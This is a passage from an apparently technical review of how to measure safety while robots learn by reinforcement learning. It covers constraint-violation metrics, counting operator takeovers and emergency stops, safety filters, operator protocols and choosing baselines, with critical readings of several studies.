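This matters especially for Lagrangian methods, because their cost often oscillates as the penalty adjusts. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), earlier proofs for these methods covered only the signed version. When a paper guarantees that violations "vanish", it is therefore worth checking whether it takes the positive part before or after adding up the episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) takes it after, so run A would still score zero.

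Other recent proofs use measures in which safe episodes cannot cancel out unsafe ones. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a bound on positive-part violation that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes allow about ten times as much violation. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) gives a bound that barely grows. Its algorithm uses a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it over time. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee on reward. Both results hold for idealised problems, with a finite number of states or a linear structure, so they are not guarantees for a walking robot.

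Some cancellation remains even in the positive-part version, because $C_k$ is an average over possible episodes. A team training on hardware can avoid this by using the recorded cost of every training episode to calculate each episode's excess before averaging. For a policy that costs 50 in half its episodes and nothing in the rest, this gives an average excess of half the budget instead of zero.

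### The longest unsafe stretch

A single ten-second overload is more likely to burn out a motor than ten one-second overloads, but neither the cost rate nor the average excess distinguishes between the two cases.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. A learner collects episodes in batches and updates its policy after each batch. For a batch $D$, let $m_\tau$ be the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$, and let $l_\tau$ be the length of that episode. Then

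$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\qquad\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{MCC}_D\right]$$

In practice the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode in that part, find the longest unsafe stretch and divide it by the episode's length.
3. Keep only the highest value in each batch.
4. Keep only the worst batches, for example the worst tenth.
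5. Average what is left.

If a batch contains three 50-step episodes whose longest unsafe stretches are 3, 8 and 5 steps, its value is 8/50, or 0.16.

The paper tests the measure on simulated tasks with three runs per method. In the hardest version of one task, a point has to move towards the centre of a circle while avoiding a forbidden zone, and episodes last up to 50 steps. CPO and an off-policy method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, meaning they spent the same share of training in the forbidden zone, but WCSAC's worst visits lasted much longer. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50, which correspond to unsafe stretches of about 10 and 25 steps in full-length episodes.

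This comparison is biased against CPO because the batches differed in size. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. If one episode in ten contains a long unsafe stretch, a batch of ten independent episodes has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such episode, compared with 10 per cent for a batch of one. CPO had shorter unsafe stretches despite this bias, so the finding is probably sound.

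The paper also concludes that the off-policy method SAC-LB explored more safely than the on-policy method TRPO-Lag, but this conclusion is less secure. It is based on a simulated hopping task in which SAC-LB had an EMCC of 0.76 in the first third of training and TRPO-Lag had 0.85. TRPO-Lag again had ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB had one, so the batch size alone might explain the difference. Taking each maximum over the same number of episodes would solve the problem.

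Dividing by the episode's length can also make a short unsafe stretch look worse than a long one. The paper does this so that a method cannot look safe merely because its episodes end early. But a robot that falls after 10 steps, including 8 consecutive unsafe ones, has a value of 0.8, while one with 40 consecutive unsafe steps out of 100 has a value of 0.4, even though its unsafe stretch lasted five times as long. A team worried about overheating would do better to report the longest stretch in seconds.

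A reliably unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. In the circle task, TRPO-Lag learned to cut straight through the forbidden zone. Because the crossing was short, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last two thirds of training, but its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode, above the limit of 5. The paper therefore recommends reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

### Dividing successes by violations

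None of the measures so far includes progress on the task, which is why an inactive robot does so well on them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tried to fix this by combining both in one number. Their method adds a recovery policy to the policy that learns the task. At each point in training they calculate

$$\frac{S+1}{V+1}$$

where $S$ is the number of task successes so far and $V$ is the number of constraint violations. They add 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Their reason for using a single number is that all the methods they compare trade safety against progress, and the ratio is meant to show how efficiently each one does it. They also leave out the reward per episode, since their episodes end as soon as the robot succeeds or violates a constraint.

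The ratio behaves strangely in some simple cases:

| Invented robot | Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Learns the task with many accidents | 50 | 60 | 0.84 |
| Succeeds rarely, with no accidents | 5 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Succeeds often, with some accidents | 500 | 99 | 5.01 |

The robot that never moves scores higher than the one that has completed the task 50 times. Early violations also count for far more than later ones, since the first halves the ratio and the hundredth lowers it by 1 per cent. A gearbox costs the same to replace each time, so the first breakage should not count for much more than the rest.

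The ratio also rises with the length of training. If a robot has 50 violations while it is learning and none afterwards, its ratio is about 2 after 100 successes and about 20 after 1000. The ratios of two methods are therefore comparable only after the same number of episodes.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise this ratio. This is consistent, but the resulting settings suit one particular trade-off between success and safety. They conclude that, in simulation, their method balances success and safety 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. A reader cannot tell from this whether the robot succeeded more often, violated fewer constraints, or both.

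But they also report successes and violations separately. In one simulated task, the robot has to lift a red block without toppling the others. The version of their method that plans its recovery actions with a learned model of the robot's surroundings had more successes than any competing method and the fewest violations. These two counts are better evidence than the ratio, since no one has to decide how many successes a violation is worth. When one method has more successes and another has fewer violations, the ratio can still rank them, but the ranking depends on a trade-off that may not suit the laboratory.

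### Falls until the robot can do the task

A laboratory that wants a walking robot could instead ask how many falls it will take to get one. *SafeExplorer* measures this as *falls-to-success*, the number of falls before the reward reaches a fixed threshold:

$$F=N(t^*),\qquad t^*=\min\{\,t:\ \bar r(u)\ge r^*\ \text{for all}\ u\in[t,\,t+w]\,\}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of falls up to time $t$, $r^*$ is the threshold, and $\bar r(u)$ is the average of the most recent rewards at time $u$. The average has to reach the threshold and stay there for a window of length $w$, which covers about 5 per cent of the recorded points in the run.

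The requirement to stay above the threshold is a *persistence rule*. Without it, a run could count as a success because one lucky evaluation pushed the average briefly above the threshold. The rule makes a large difference for some methods. On the simulated Go1, PPO succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with the rule and would have succeeded in all 10 without it. The study's own method would have had 120 falls without the rule instead of 154.

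The choice of threshold can also change which method looks better, so *SafeExplorer* reports results at seven thresholds per task. On HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, the lowest threshold was a reward of 2400. A Lagrangian version of PPO reached it in all ten runs after about one fall, while the study's own method reached it in nine runs after about eight falls. At thresholds of 2850 and above, no other method both succeeded more often and had fewer falls than the study's own.

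Some runs never reach the threshold. For such a run, we know only that success would have taken at least as many falls as it contained. Statisticians call such a value *censored*. Recovery times are censored in the same way when a medical trial ends before some patients have recovered.

Replacing the missing value with the total number of falls would be wrong, because a robot that stood still throughout training would score zero and rank as the safest. Leaving out the unsuccessful runs is also misleading, because a method could fail in nine runs out of ten and be judged only on the tenth. *SafeExplorer* averages over the successful runs, but it also states how many there were and gives a lower bound that includes the unsuccessful ones.

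The HalfCheetah results show why the number of successes has to appear next to the average number of falls. At the main threshold of 4800, the study's method succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs, with an average of about 27 falls before success. Yet the average number of falls in all of training, over all ten runs, was only 15, because the seven unsuccessful runs had fewer falls than the three successful ones. Neither average shows on its own that fewer falls went with less success.

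Falls-to-success also leaves out falls that happen after the threshold. This hardly matters in the STRIDE runs, because the robots almost stopped falling once they could walk. On Ant, however, *SafeExplorer*'s method reached the threshold after about 24 falls and averaged 866 by the end of training. One likely reason for the later falls is that the method gradually widens the region in which the learning policy may act without help. A team using this method could expect a few dozen falls if it stopped training at the threshold, but hundreds if it used the full training time.

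The count also begins with the main training run, so it excludes the 17,723 falls on Ant during recovery-policy training.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

No single measure suits every decision, and each one needs some other figure beside it:

| Purpose | Measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate repairs for a planned run | Total unsafe events, by type | Hours of operation |
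| Compare methods after equal training | Total unsafe events or cost rate | Reward or task successes |
| Plan how often someone must attend | Events per hour in the laboratory, early and late in training | Time per reset |
| Check whether a method kept to its budget | Average excess, calculated per episode | The budget and the cost rate |
| Assess overheating or sustained load | Longest unsafe stretch, in seconds | Number of episodes searched |
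| Find the method that reaches a useful skill with the least harm | Falls-to-success | Threshold, number of successful runs and falls afterwards |
| Tune a method automatically with one score | Successes divided by violations | Both counts |

A team should also plot the cumulative number of unsafe events against hours of operation, with one line for each training run, whichever measure it chooses. Suppose two robots each fall 100 times in ten hours. One falls only in the first two hours, and the other falls ten times every hour. Their totals and average hourly rates are identical, but the first robot has learned to stay upright and the second has not. On the plot, the first robot's line rises steeply and then goes flat, while the second's climbs steadily.

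The height of the line at any point is the total number of falls so far, and its slope is the current rate, so a reader can calculate the falls per hour over any period. With a reward curve on the same time axis, they can also estimate falls-to-success for a threshold they choose. If the published summary is badly chosen, they can work out a different one. They cannot recover the average excess or the longest unsafe stretch from these curves, so the team should also publish the cost of each episode and the duration of each event.

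The plot has to include every event. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, comes close to a full record for several simulated tasks. It shows the distribution of episode costs over all of training, from more than five runs per method, and discusses the extremes as a sign of unstable learning. But it first removes all points more than three standard deviations from the mean. These may be the worst accidents in a safety record, although removing such points is a common way to clean noisy data.

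## Counting human interventions, resets and emergency stops

Studies on real robots often report how many times a person intervened. Some authors use this count as evidence of safety, others as evidence that the training took little work. An intervention occurs when a person or software takes control from the learning policy. Interventions are easier to record than falls or hard contacts, because a pedal or joystick can log them without an extra sensor on the robot, but they are harder to interpret because people step in for many reasons besides danger.

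### Six kinds of event

| Event | Example | What the count measures | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety takeover | A person steers the arm away from a camera it is about to hit | Dangerous situations that the person noticed in time | The operator, who has to watch constantly |
| Task correction | A person turns a peg so that it fits the hole | How often the policy needs help with the task | The operator, who does part of the robot's work |
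| Manual reset | A person carries the robot back to the middle of the room | Situations the robot cannot get out of by itself | The operator, while the robot stands idle |
| Automatic recovery | A program stands the robot up after a fall | Failures or near-failures that software handles | The robot's hardware, and whoever wrote the program |
| Protective stop | The arm halts when a sensor detects a person nearby | Breaches of limits in the robot's safety system | The robot's brakes and gears, and the training time |
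| Emergency stop | A person presses the red button | Situations that someone judged too dangerous to continue | Everyone, since the session halts until somebody restarts it |

A single accident can lead to several recorded events. If an arm hits the table, its controller may halt it, and a person may then have to put the objects back. The team should log the protective stop and the manual reset under one incident number, so that readers can count accidents as well as the stops and resets they caused.

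Safety takeovers and task corrections look identical in a log that records only who had control. Most published intervention rates combine the two, so readers often can't tell how much of a reduction comes from fewer safety takeovers.

### Stops

The current international standard for industrial robots is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). According to iTeh's summary, it has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. Manufacturers' manuals describe how these stops work in practice.

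An emergency stop overrides every other control. ABB's manual for one of its arms defines it as a state that removes power from the motors and lasts until somebody resets it by hand. A protective stop comes from the robot's safeguards. The manual page *Robot stopping functions*, which refers to the standard's 2011 edition, gives the example of a sensor that detects a person and signals the controller to halt. It adds that an emergency stop complements such safeguards and must not replace them.

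A normal stop ends motion when nothing is wrong. IBF Solutions explains that one purpose of this function is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Such misuse can also distort research data. If an operator uses the emergency stop to end every unpromising episode, the log will contain dozens of emergency stops, perhaps none of them made in response to an emergency.

The *stop category* describes how the robot halts, not why. In Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the arm brakes under control along its path and then loses power. In a category 2 stop, it brakes under control and stays powered. A team concerned about wear should log the category as well as the reason, since a category 0 stop is likely hardest on the gears.

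Researchers use the term "emergency stop" more loosely. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues wanted to avoid an "emergency stop" that triggered automatically at the arm's limits. Universal Robots would call that a protective stop, which its arms make when they exceed a safety-related limit. A paper should therefore state whether a person or the controller triggered each stop. Controllers can log their own stops. The OPC Foundation's *ProtectiveStopFunctionType ObjectType Definition*, part of a data standard for robots, includes a field that shows whether a protective stop is active.

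The ISO standard covers industrial robots. A home-made walking robot may have only a power switch, but its operators can still record who halted it and why.

### Zero interventions, unknown falls

In 2020, Ha and colleagues reported the lack of human help as a main result of their study of the four-legged Minitaur robot. They wrote that an earlier system for learning to walk on a real robot had needed more than a hundred manual resets, largely because a robot that only learns to walk forwards soon leaves the training area.

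The team solved this by teaching the robot to walk forwards and backwards in the same session. Before each episode, a program chose the direction that led towards the centre of the training area. Once the robot could move a little in both directions, it mostly kept itself inside the area. The team also hung the cables from a rod that swung round to follow the robot, because it often got tangled in them when it turned.

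On flat ground, two of the three training runs needed no human intervention, and the third needed two manual resets when the robot got stuck in a corner. Each run took about an hour and a half. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats with crevices, and needed 20 to 30 manual resets. If that range applies to each surface, somebody had to reset the robot every 9 to 17 minutes on average, compared with twice in about four and a half hours on flat ground.

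Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets on the soft and uneven surfaces largely to the smaller training areas. The flat area measured 5 by 2 metres, and the mattress 1.85 by 1.3 metres. In simulation, too, the robot left small areas more often than large ones. The number of manual resets therefore depends partly on the size of the training area, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that a surface is more dangerous, and a laboratory could reduce the count by clearing more space.

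The robot may have fallen on flat ground even where the intervention count was zero, because Ha and colleagues had designed a stand-up controller, a program that put the Minitaur back on its feet without a person's help. They don't report how often the robot fell on hardware, but in simulation it fell about 40 times during training with their method. A real run with 40 falls would have included 40 impacts and, at 12 seconds per recovery, eight minutes of getting up, and could still have needed no interventions.

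This is an achievement in automation, and a laboratory short of staff would value it. To judge safety as well, readers need to know how many times the stand-up controller ran, which a program can count automatically.

### How often, or for how long

A team can count human takeovers or measure the share of steps under human control, and the two can change by very different amounts. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) trained a real two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With a standard method that also imitates human corrections, a person took over 36 times and controlled 25.2 per cent of the steps. With the paper's own method, also called Q-OIL, a person took over 17 times and controlled 18.1 per cent. Takeovers fell by 53 per cent, but the share of steps under human control fell by only 28 per cent. If the two training runs were equally long, the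 average takeover lasted about 50 per cent longer with Q-OIL.

The share of steps under operator control is the better measure of workload. The number of takeovers is usually more informative about safety, provided it includes only takeovers made for safety reasons. A near-collision is one dangerous situation whether the operator needs two steps or fifty to correct it.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of steps under human control. Its system, WHIRL, trains a 16-joint robot hand mounted on an arm. The operator presses a foot pedal to take over, then controls the hand with a glove and the arm with a joystick. WHIRL records the pedal's state at every step and uses the record to train a model that predicts when the operator is about to take over. The policy then learns to avoid actions that the model expects to lead to a takeover.

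Their main measure covers the five most recent episodes:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k}u_i}{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k}T_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of the latest episode, $T_i$ is the length of episode $i$ in steps, and $u_i$ is the number of those steps under the operator's control. A value of 0.1 means that the operator controlled a tenth of the steps in the last five episodes. Adding up the steps before dividing gives more weight to long episodes and long interventions.

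In a task where the robot had to pull open a drawer, $\rho_k$ at the end of training was 0.113 for a comparison method without the predictive model and 0.018 for WHIRL, a reduction of 84 per cent. An episode lasts at most 22.5 seconds, so the last five take less than two minutes. If all five ran to full length, the operator's share would be about 13 seconds with the comparison method and 2 seconds with WHIRL.

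Yin and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 84 per cent in operator-controlled training steps, but the figure applies only to the end of training. The reduction over a whole run, which requires summing $u_i$ over all its episodes, could be quite different. On the drawer task, WHIRL briefly needed more help early on, before the model had been trained on enough takeovers to predict them.

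The study has a fixed takeover rule, which makes its numbers easier to interpret than most. The operator was to take over only when the robot was about to leave the workspace or drop the object, and to hand back control once the failure was averted. In the appendix, however, the second condition is that the robot *has* dropped the object or visibly lost its grip. This matters for a safety count because a takeover after a drop responds to an unsafe event instead of preventing it. Picking up a dropped cube is also closer to a task correction than to a safety takeover, so $\rho_k$ combines both kinds of intervention even under this rule.

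Each method had only one training run per task, and one operator, who knew which method was running, supervised them all. An operator who expects WHIRL to do well may wait slightly longer before pressing the pedal. To check the results without relying on the operator's judgement, Yin and colleagues tested the trained policies with the pedal disabled. On the drawer task, WHIRL succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the comparison method in 15. This supports the claim that WHIRL learned the task better, but it is weaker evidence about safety because timeouts, drops and departures from the workspace all count equally as failures.

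WHIRL also learns from the same operator takeovers that the researchers use to evaluate it. If the operator regularly overlooks a hazard, the policy gets no takeovers from which to learn to avoid it, and the hazard doesn't raise the intervention rate either. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions reflect the operator's habits.

### When software does the intervening

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the operator's work to software. While a real arm learns a task, a program estimates how close the arm is to succeeding. If this estimate stalls or declines over several steps, the program takes control and steers the arm towards a more promising situation from earlier recordings.

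Deng and colleagues define the intervention rate as the number of steps under human control divided by all robot steps, over three training runs. Averaged over five tasks, the rate was 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL, an established method in which a person makes all the corrections, and 14.6 per cent with UniIntervene. Steps controlled by UniIntervene's recovery program, which responds to a lack of progress and not to danger, do not count as interventions. Deng and colleagues argue that most of the human effort goes into attempts that are safe but make no progress. If they are right, most of the reduction is a saving in labour and is little evidence of safer training.

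*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates for a later version of the system. People controlled 0.77 per cent of the training steps, and people and software together controlled 56.04 per cent, which left the learning policy in control for about 44 per cent. With HIL-SERL, the policy controlled a similar share, about 46 per cent, but people controlled the other 54.03 per cent.

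The purpose of the remaining human takeovers also changed. Lin and colleagues explain that software made the routine corrections and people mostly stepped in early in training, when the policy might enter unsafe states. The HIL-SERL figure includes routine corrections by people, so the drop from 54.03 to 0.77 per cent doesn't show whether dangerous situations became rarer.

Some of the human work may also have shifted from intervening to preparation and supervision. Somebody has to prepare one of the software helpers, which follows a plan of movements for the specific task. The team tested removing this helper on two tasks, and the robot learned neither without it. Somebody also has to be ready to take over. In the longest task, people controlled 0.30 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training. If an operator watched throughout, as the safety override suggests,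 the supervision took more than two hours.

The two studies share three tasks, the same model of arm and two of the methods, so their rates (in per cent of steps under human control) should be comparable:

| Task | HIL-SERL, first study | HIL-SERL, second study | UniIntervene, first study | UniIntervene, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a tube | 30.2 | 39.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5 | 63.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
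| Folding a towel | 49.8 | 76.6 | 24.1 | 32.3 |

The rate for HIL-SERL was higher in the second study on all three tasks and doubled on the whiteboard task. Lin and colleagues do not explain why. The cause could be a different operator, a different idea of when to help, or a change to the task. The rates for UniIntervene are identical in both studies on two tasks, which may mean the team reused the earlier results. If so, the second study compares rates from different sessions, and possibly from different operators.

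### Why people take over

Teegavarapu and colleagues investigated when people decide to intervene. Eight participants with experience controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. To analyse the runs, the researchers trained a reference controller that could estimate how close the robot was to success in any situation.

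Human operators tended to take over after a period in which the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal, and this was true of every participant. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The data therefore did not support the assumption, built into many simulated models of human operators, that people react to a bad action.

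People do tend to intervene when recent progress is low, but this leaves much unexplained. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts an intervention whenever recent progress is too low, and tested it on data they had set aside. It identified 61 per cent of the interventions, but only 18 per cent of its predictions were correct, compared with 8 per cent for random guesses at the right overall frequency.

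The instructions may also have influenced the result. The researchers taught the participants an intervention protocol before the study, and the participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Nothing can break in a simulator, so a person standing next to a real arm would probably pay more attention to danger and less to delay.

In 30 per cent of the takeovers, the robot finished further from its goal than it started. A high intervention rate may therefore partly reflect an unskilled operator.

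Improved safety is only one of several possible causes of a falling intervention rate. In an invented example, a robot gets into 20 dangerous situations an hour. Its operator catches 90 per cent of them and also makes 30 task corrections an hour.

| What changes | Dangerous situations per hour | Share caught | Task corrections per hour | Takeovers per hour | Dangerous situations missed per hour |
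|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 90% | 30 | 48 | 2 |
| The robot becomes safer | 10 | 90% | 30 | 39 | 1 |
| The robot gets better at the task | 20 | 90% | 10 | 28 | 2 |
| The operator trusts the robot more, or gets tired | 20 | 50% | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Takeovers fall most when the robot becomes more competent, even though its safety does not change. They fall by almost the same amount when the operator is trusting or tired as when the robot is safer, but a trusting or tired operator misses ten times as many dangers. Readers cannot distinguish these cases without further information, and disengagement reports for self-driving cars have the same problem. None of the four studies reports measuring the operator's trust or fatigue.

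### Interventions by a safety filter

A *safety filter* is a program that checks the policy's actions and overrides the dangerous ones. Unlike a human operator, it doesn't get tired, and it applies the same rule at every step. But its overrides are ambiguous in another way, since each may mean both that the filter prevented an accident and that the policy was about to cause one.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine a filter of this kind, which they call a shield. At every time step, it works as follows:

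1. It plans one step of the movement that the policy wants, followed by a braking manoeuvre to a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy during this plan, and all the space that people or obstacles could reach in the same time.
3. If the two never overlap, the robot takes the step.
4. If they might overlap, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

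The robot can always stop safely as long as it starts from a safe stop and the assumptions about its surroundings hold. The shield is designed for worst-case human movement, so it also brakes in many situations where no collision would have happened. The number of interventions is therefore not a count of prevented accidents.

Frequent braking also causes problems. Thumm and colleagues note that sudden stops can be uncomfortable for people nearby and strain the hardware, and that the robot may take considerable time to recover from a full stop. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target next to a moving person, the shield intervened in 2.5 per cent of the policy's steps, equivalent to ten interventions in a full 400-step episode. Early in training, the rate was as high as 7.5 per cent.

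One remedy is to penalise the policy for each intervention, but the right penalty is hard to find, as Ray and colleagues warned about penalties for falls. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference. A penalty of 0.1 taught the policy to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance on the task collapsed.

Thumm and colleagues instead check each action before the robot starts it. If the action could lead to braking later, their program either draws random alternatives until one passes the check or chooses a safe target close to the original one. On the simulated arm, both versions reduced the shield's interventions to about 0.25 per cent of steps, with little or no loss of performance.

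But the 0.25 per cent does not include the actions that the program replaced, and each replacement is also an intervention. The policy may be proposing as many dangerous actions as before, with the program correcting them earlier and more gently. This is still better for the gears and the person next to the robot. To show that the policy itself had become safer, the researchers would have to report how often the program replaced the policy's actions.

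A filter also protects only against the hazards it checks for. In another simulated task, where the robot had to choose the right button, it still pressed wrong ones because the shield did not check for that mistake. In these navigation tasks, the shield also knew the exact position of every obstacle, which a real robot would have to estimate. Thumm and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real arm, but they measured the intervention rates in simulation.

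A team that uses a filter should report how often the filter changed the policy's action, how often it stopped the robot, and how many unsafe events still happened. If the filter changes many actions and no unsafe events happen, the system is safe but depends on the filter. If unsafe events happen and the filter changes few actions, it is missing some hazards.

### A protocol for operators

The most important precaution with human operators is a written takeover rule that the team agrees on before training. It should state when to take over, when to hand back control and what to leave alone. For a robot that opens drawers, the rule could be to take over when the gripper is within 2 cm of the workspace limit and still moving towards it, and to hand back control once it is 5 cm inside. If operators may also help with the task, they need a separate rule for that, such as stepping in after 20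 seconds without progress. Without one, a patient operator and an impatient one will produce different intervention rates for the same robot.

Each takeover should get a reason code. Five codes are enough for most purposes: danger, lack of progress, manual reset, equipment fault and unsure. The operator can press a key to record the code when handing back control, and a colleague can check the codes against the video. The team can then report takeovers for danger separately and avoid counting equipment faults, such as tangled cables and failed cameras, against the learning method.

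If possible, operators should not know which method is running. Yin and colleagues write that their operator necessarily knew. Teams can sometimes avoid this by having a colleague shuffle the order of the training runs and start each one under a coded name. Blinding may still fail if one method moves the robot in a recognisable way or if a recovery program visibly takes over. The team can check by asking the operators afterwards to guess the method. If they guess correctly much more often than expected by chance, the team should report the takeovers as unblinded.

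Several operators should take part, and each should supervise every method. If one person supervises method A and another supervises method B, readers cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the operator. In a second simulated experiment, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people each supervise six methods on two tasks, which took 48 training runs. Few laboratories could do that many runs on hardware, but even two operators who each supervise both methods, in opposite orders, can show whether the ranking depends on the operator.

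The team also needs to log the operators' errors. These are *missed* takeovers, which the rule required but nobody made, and *unnecessary* takeovers, which the rule did not require. To find both, a reviewer who doesn't know which method is being tested can apply the written rule to a random sample of the recordings, including stretches without takeovers. The reviewer can't know what the robot would have done without the takeover, so "unnecessary" only means that the operator departed from the rule.

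A log of the dangerous situations an operator caught and missed helps show whether takeovers fell because the robot became safer or because the operator missed more. Suppose an operator takes over for danger 18 times in the first hour and misses 2 dangerous situations, then takes over 9 times in the third hour and misses 7. Takeovers have fallen by half, but dangerous situations have fallen only from 20 to 16. A team making a claim about safety should report both the caught and the missed situations.

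A short test can detect the same drift without a full review. The operators watch the same twenty video clips at the start and end of a session and press the pedal when they would take over. If they press later the second time, or not at all, the team should shorten the shifts.

Takeover rules should not discourage operators from pressing the emergency stop. An operator who presses it in a situation the rules don't cover may have noticed a hazard the team overlooked, so the team should review the recording before training continues.

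## Comparing methods on equal terms

Shithil and Liu's real robot arm averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session while learning to insert a USB connector. Whether 15 is low depends on how many the same arm would have had without the safety system, or with a simpler one. A *baseline* is a method run for this comparison, and how large a safety improvement appears can depend on the baseline as much as on the new method.

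### Choosing the baselines

A claim of safer learning needs four baselines, because a low count has several possible explanations.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The same learner without the safety part | Whether the safety part reduces unsafe events at all |
| The same learner with a simple penalty for unsafe events | Whether anything more complicated is worth building |
| A strong earlier method for safe learning | Whether the new method improves on what is available |
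| A cautious controller that barely explores | How much harm the learning causes, and what it gains |

The simulation study *SafeExplorer* illustrates how much the choice matters. Its headline result is that its method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than standard PPO on three simulated robots. PPO has no safety mechanism, so this comparison covers only the first row of the table above. The study also ran several safe-learning methods, and the results look different next to whichever of those fell least:

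| Simulated robot | Falls, PPO | Falls, safest earlier method | Falls, study's method | Compared with PPO | Compared with the safest earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3899 | 9 (PPO-Lagrangian) | 15 | 255 times fewer | 1.7 times more |
| Ant | 37,600 | 838 (CPO) | 866 | 43 times fewer | About equal |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 1753 (adapted Recovery RL) | 830 | 21 times fewer | 2.1 times fewer |

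The HalfCheetah counts vary so much between runs that 9 and 15 are not meaningfully different. So on HalfCheetah and Ant, the new method is about as safe as the best earlier one. Its advantage is in performance, which is useful but is a different result from "255 times fewer falls". Its reward was 3855 against PPO-Lagrangian's 2743 on HalfCheetah, and more than twice CPO's on Ant.

Recovery RL is labeled "adapted" in the table because *SafeExplorer* tested a modified version. The original uses an off-policy learner and a learned estimate of danger. The adapted version uses neither, so that the comparison covers only how each method uses the data it collects while the recovery policy is in control. On Ant, the adapted version fell 51,987 times, more than PPO with no recovery policy. Because of these changes, the count should not be taken as a measurement of the original Recovery RL.

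Simple penalties are often hard to beat. Ha and colleagues compared several in simulation, with five training runs per setting. The simulated robot fell about 40 times with their own method, which adjusts the weight of the safety term automatically during training, and over 100 times with soft actor-critic and no safety term. But it fell less often with soft actor-critic and a fixed, well-chosen penalty weight than with their method.

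Ha and colleagues reply that nobody could search for the right penalty weight on a real robot. Their numbers support this, since a single trial run with the weight at zero would cause over 100 falls, more than two complete runs of the automatic method combined. A tuned penalty is therefore a fair baseline only if the falls during tuning are reported alongside its result. Thananjeyan and colleagues, who developed Recovery RL, also included a fixed penalty in their simulated experiments, citing its "surprising efficacy and simplicity".

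None of these studies, nor Shithil and Liu's, includes a cautious controller. For the USB task, a team could train one to imitate recorded demonstrations, then run it slowly, with a low force limit and no exploration. Suppose it inserted the connector in 60 per cent of attempts and had 2 unsafe events in three hours. A learning method with 83 per cent success and 15 unsafe events would then have a success rate 23 percentage points higher but 13 more unsafe events, and a laboratory could decide whether the extra successes justified the extra events.

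### Six methods on one real arm

Unusually, Shithil and Liu ran five baselines on the physical robot. Their method, SEVI, adds a *safety critic* and a recovery policy to a standard learner. The safety critic is a neural network that assesses each action before the arm carries it out, and the recovery policy takes over when the assessment is bad.

The critic produces two numbers. The first is a risk estimate, $\hat Q_{\text{risk}}$, the chance that the action will lead to a violation, with less weight on violations further in the future. The second measures how little the critic knows about the situation:

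$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The network outputs $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$ for every action. Training is meant to make $\nu$ and $\alpha$ larger where the network has seen plenty of similar experience, which makes the uncertainty smaller. On the USB task, the arm then follows this rule:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{if } \hat Q_{\text{risk}}\ge 0.65\ \text{ or }\ \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}\ge 0.45\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

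Here $a_t^{\text{task}}$ is the action the learning policy proposes at step $t$, and $a_t^{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy's action. The recovery policy was trained in advance on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm from a near-failure back to safety. Control returns to the learning policy once its proposals pass both tests.

Each of the six methods trained in three separate sessions of three hours. Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events over each whole session and then tested the final policy in 50 attempts. These are the averages:

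| Method | Safety part | Success | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | None | 71% | 56 |
| SAC | None | 61% | 49 |
| SAC-C | Penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| SQRL-style | Recovery policy, triggered by a conventional risk estimate | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | Recovery policy, triggered by SEVI's risk estimate | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI | Recovery policy, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

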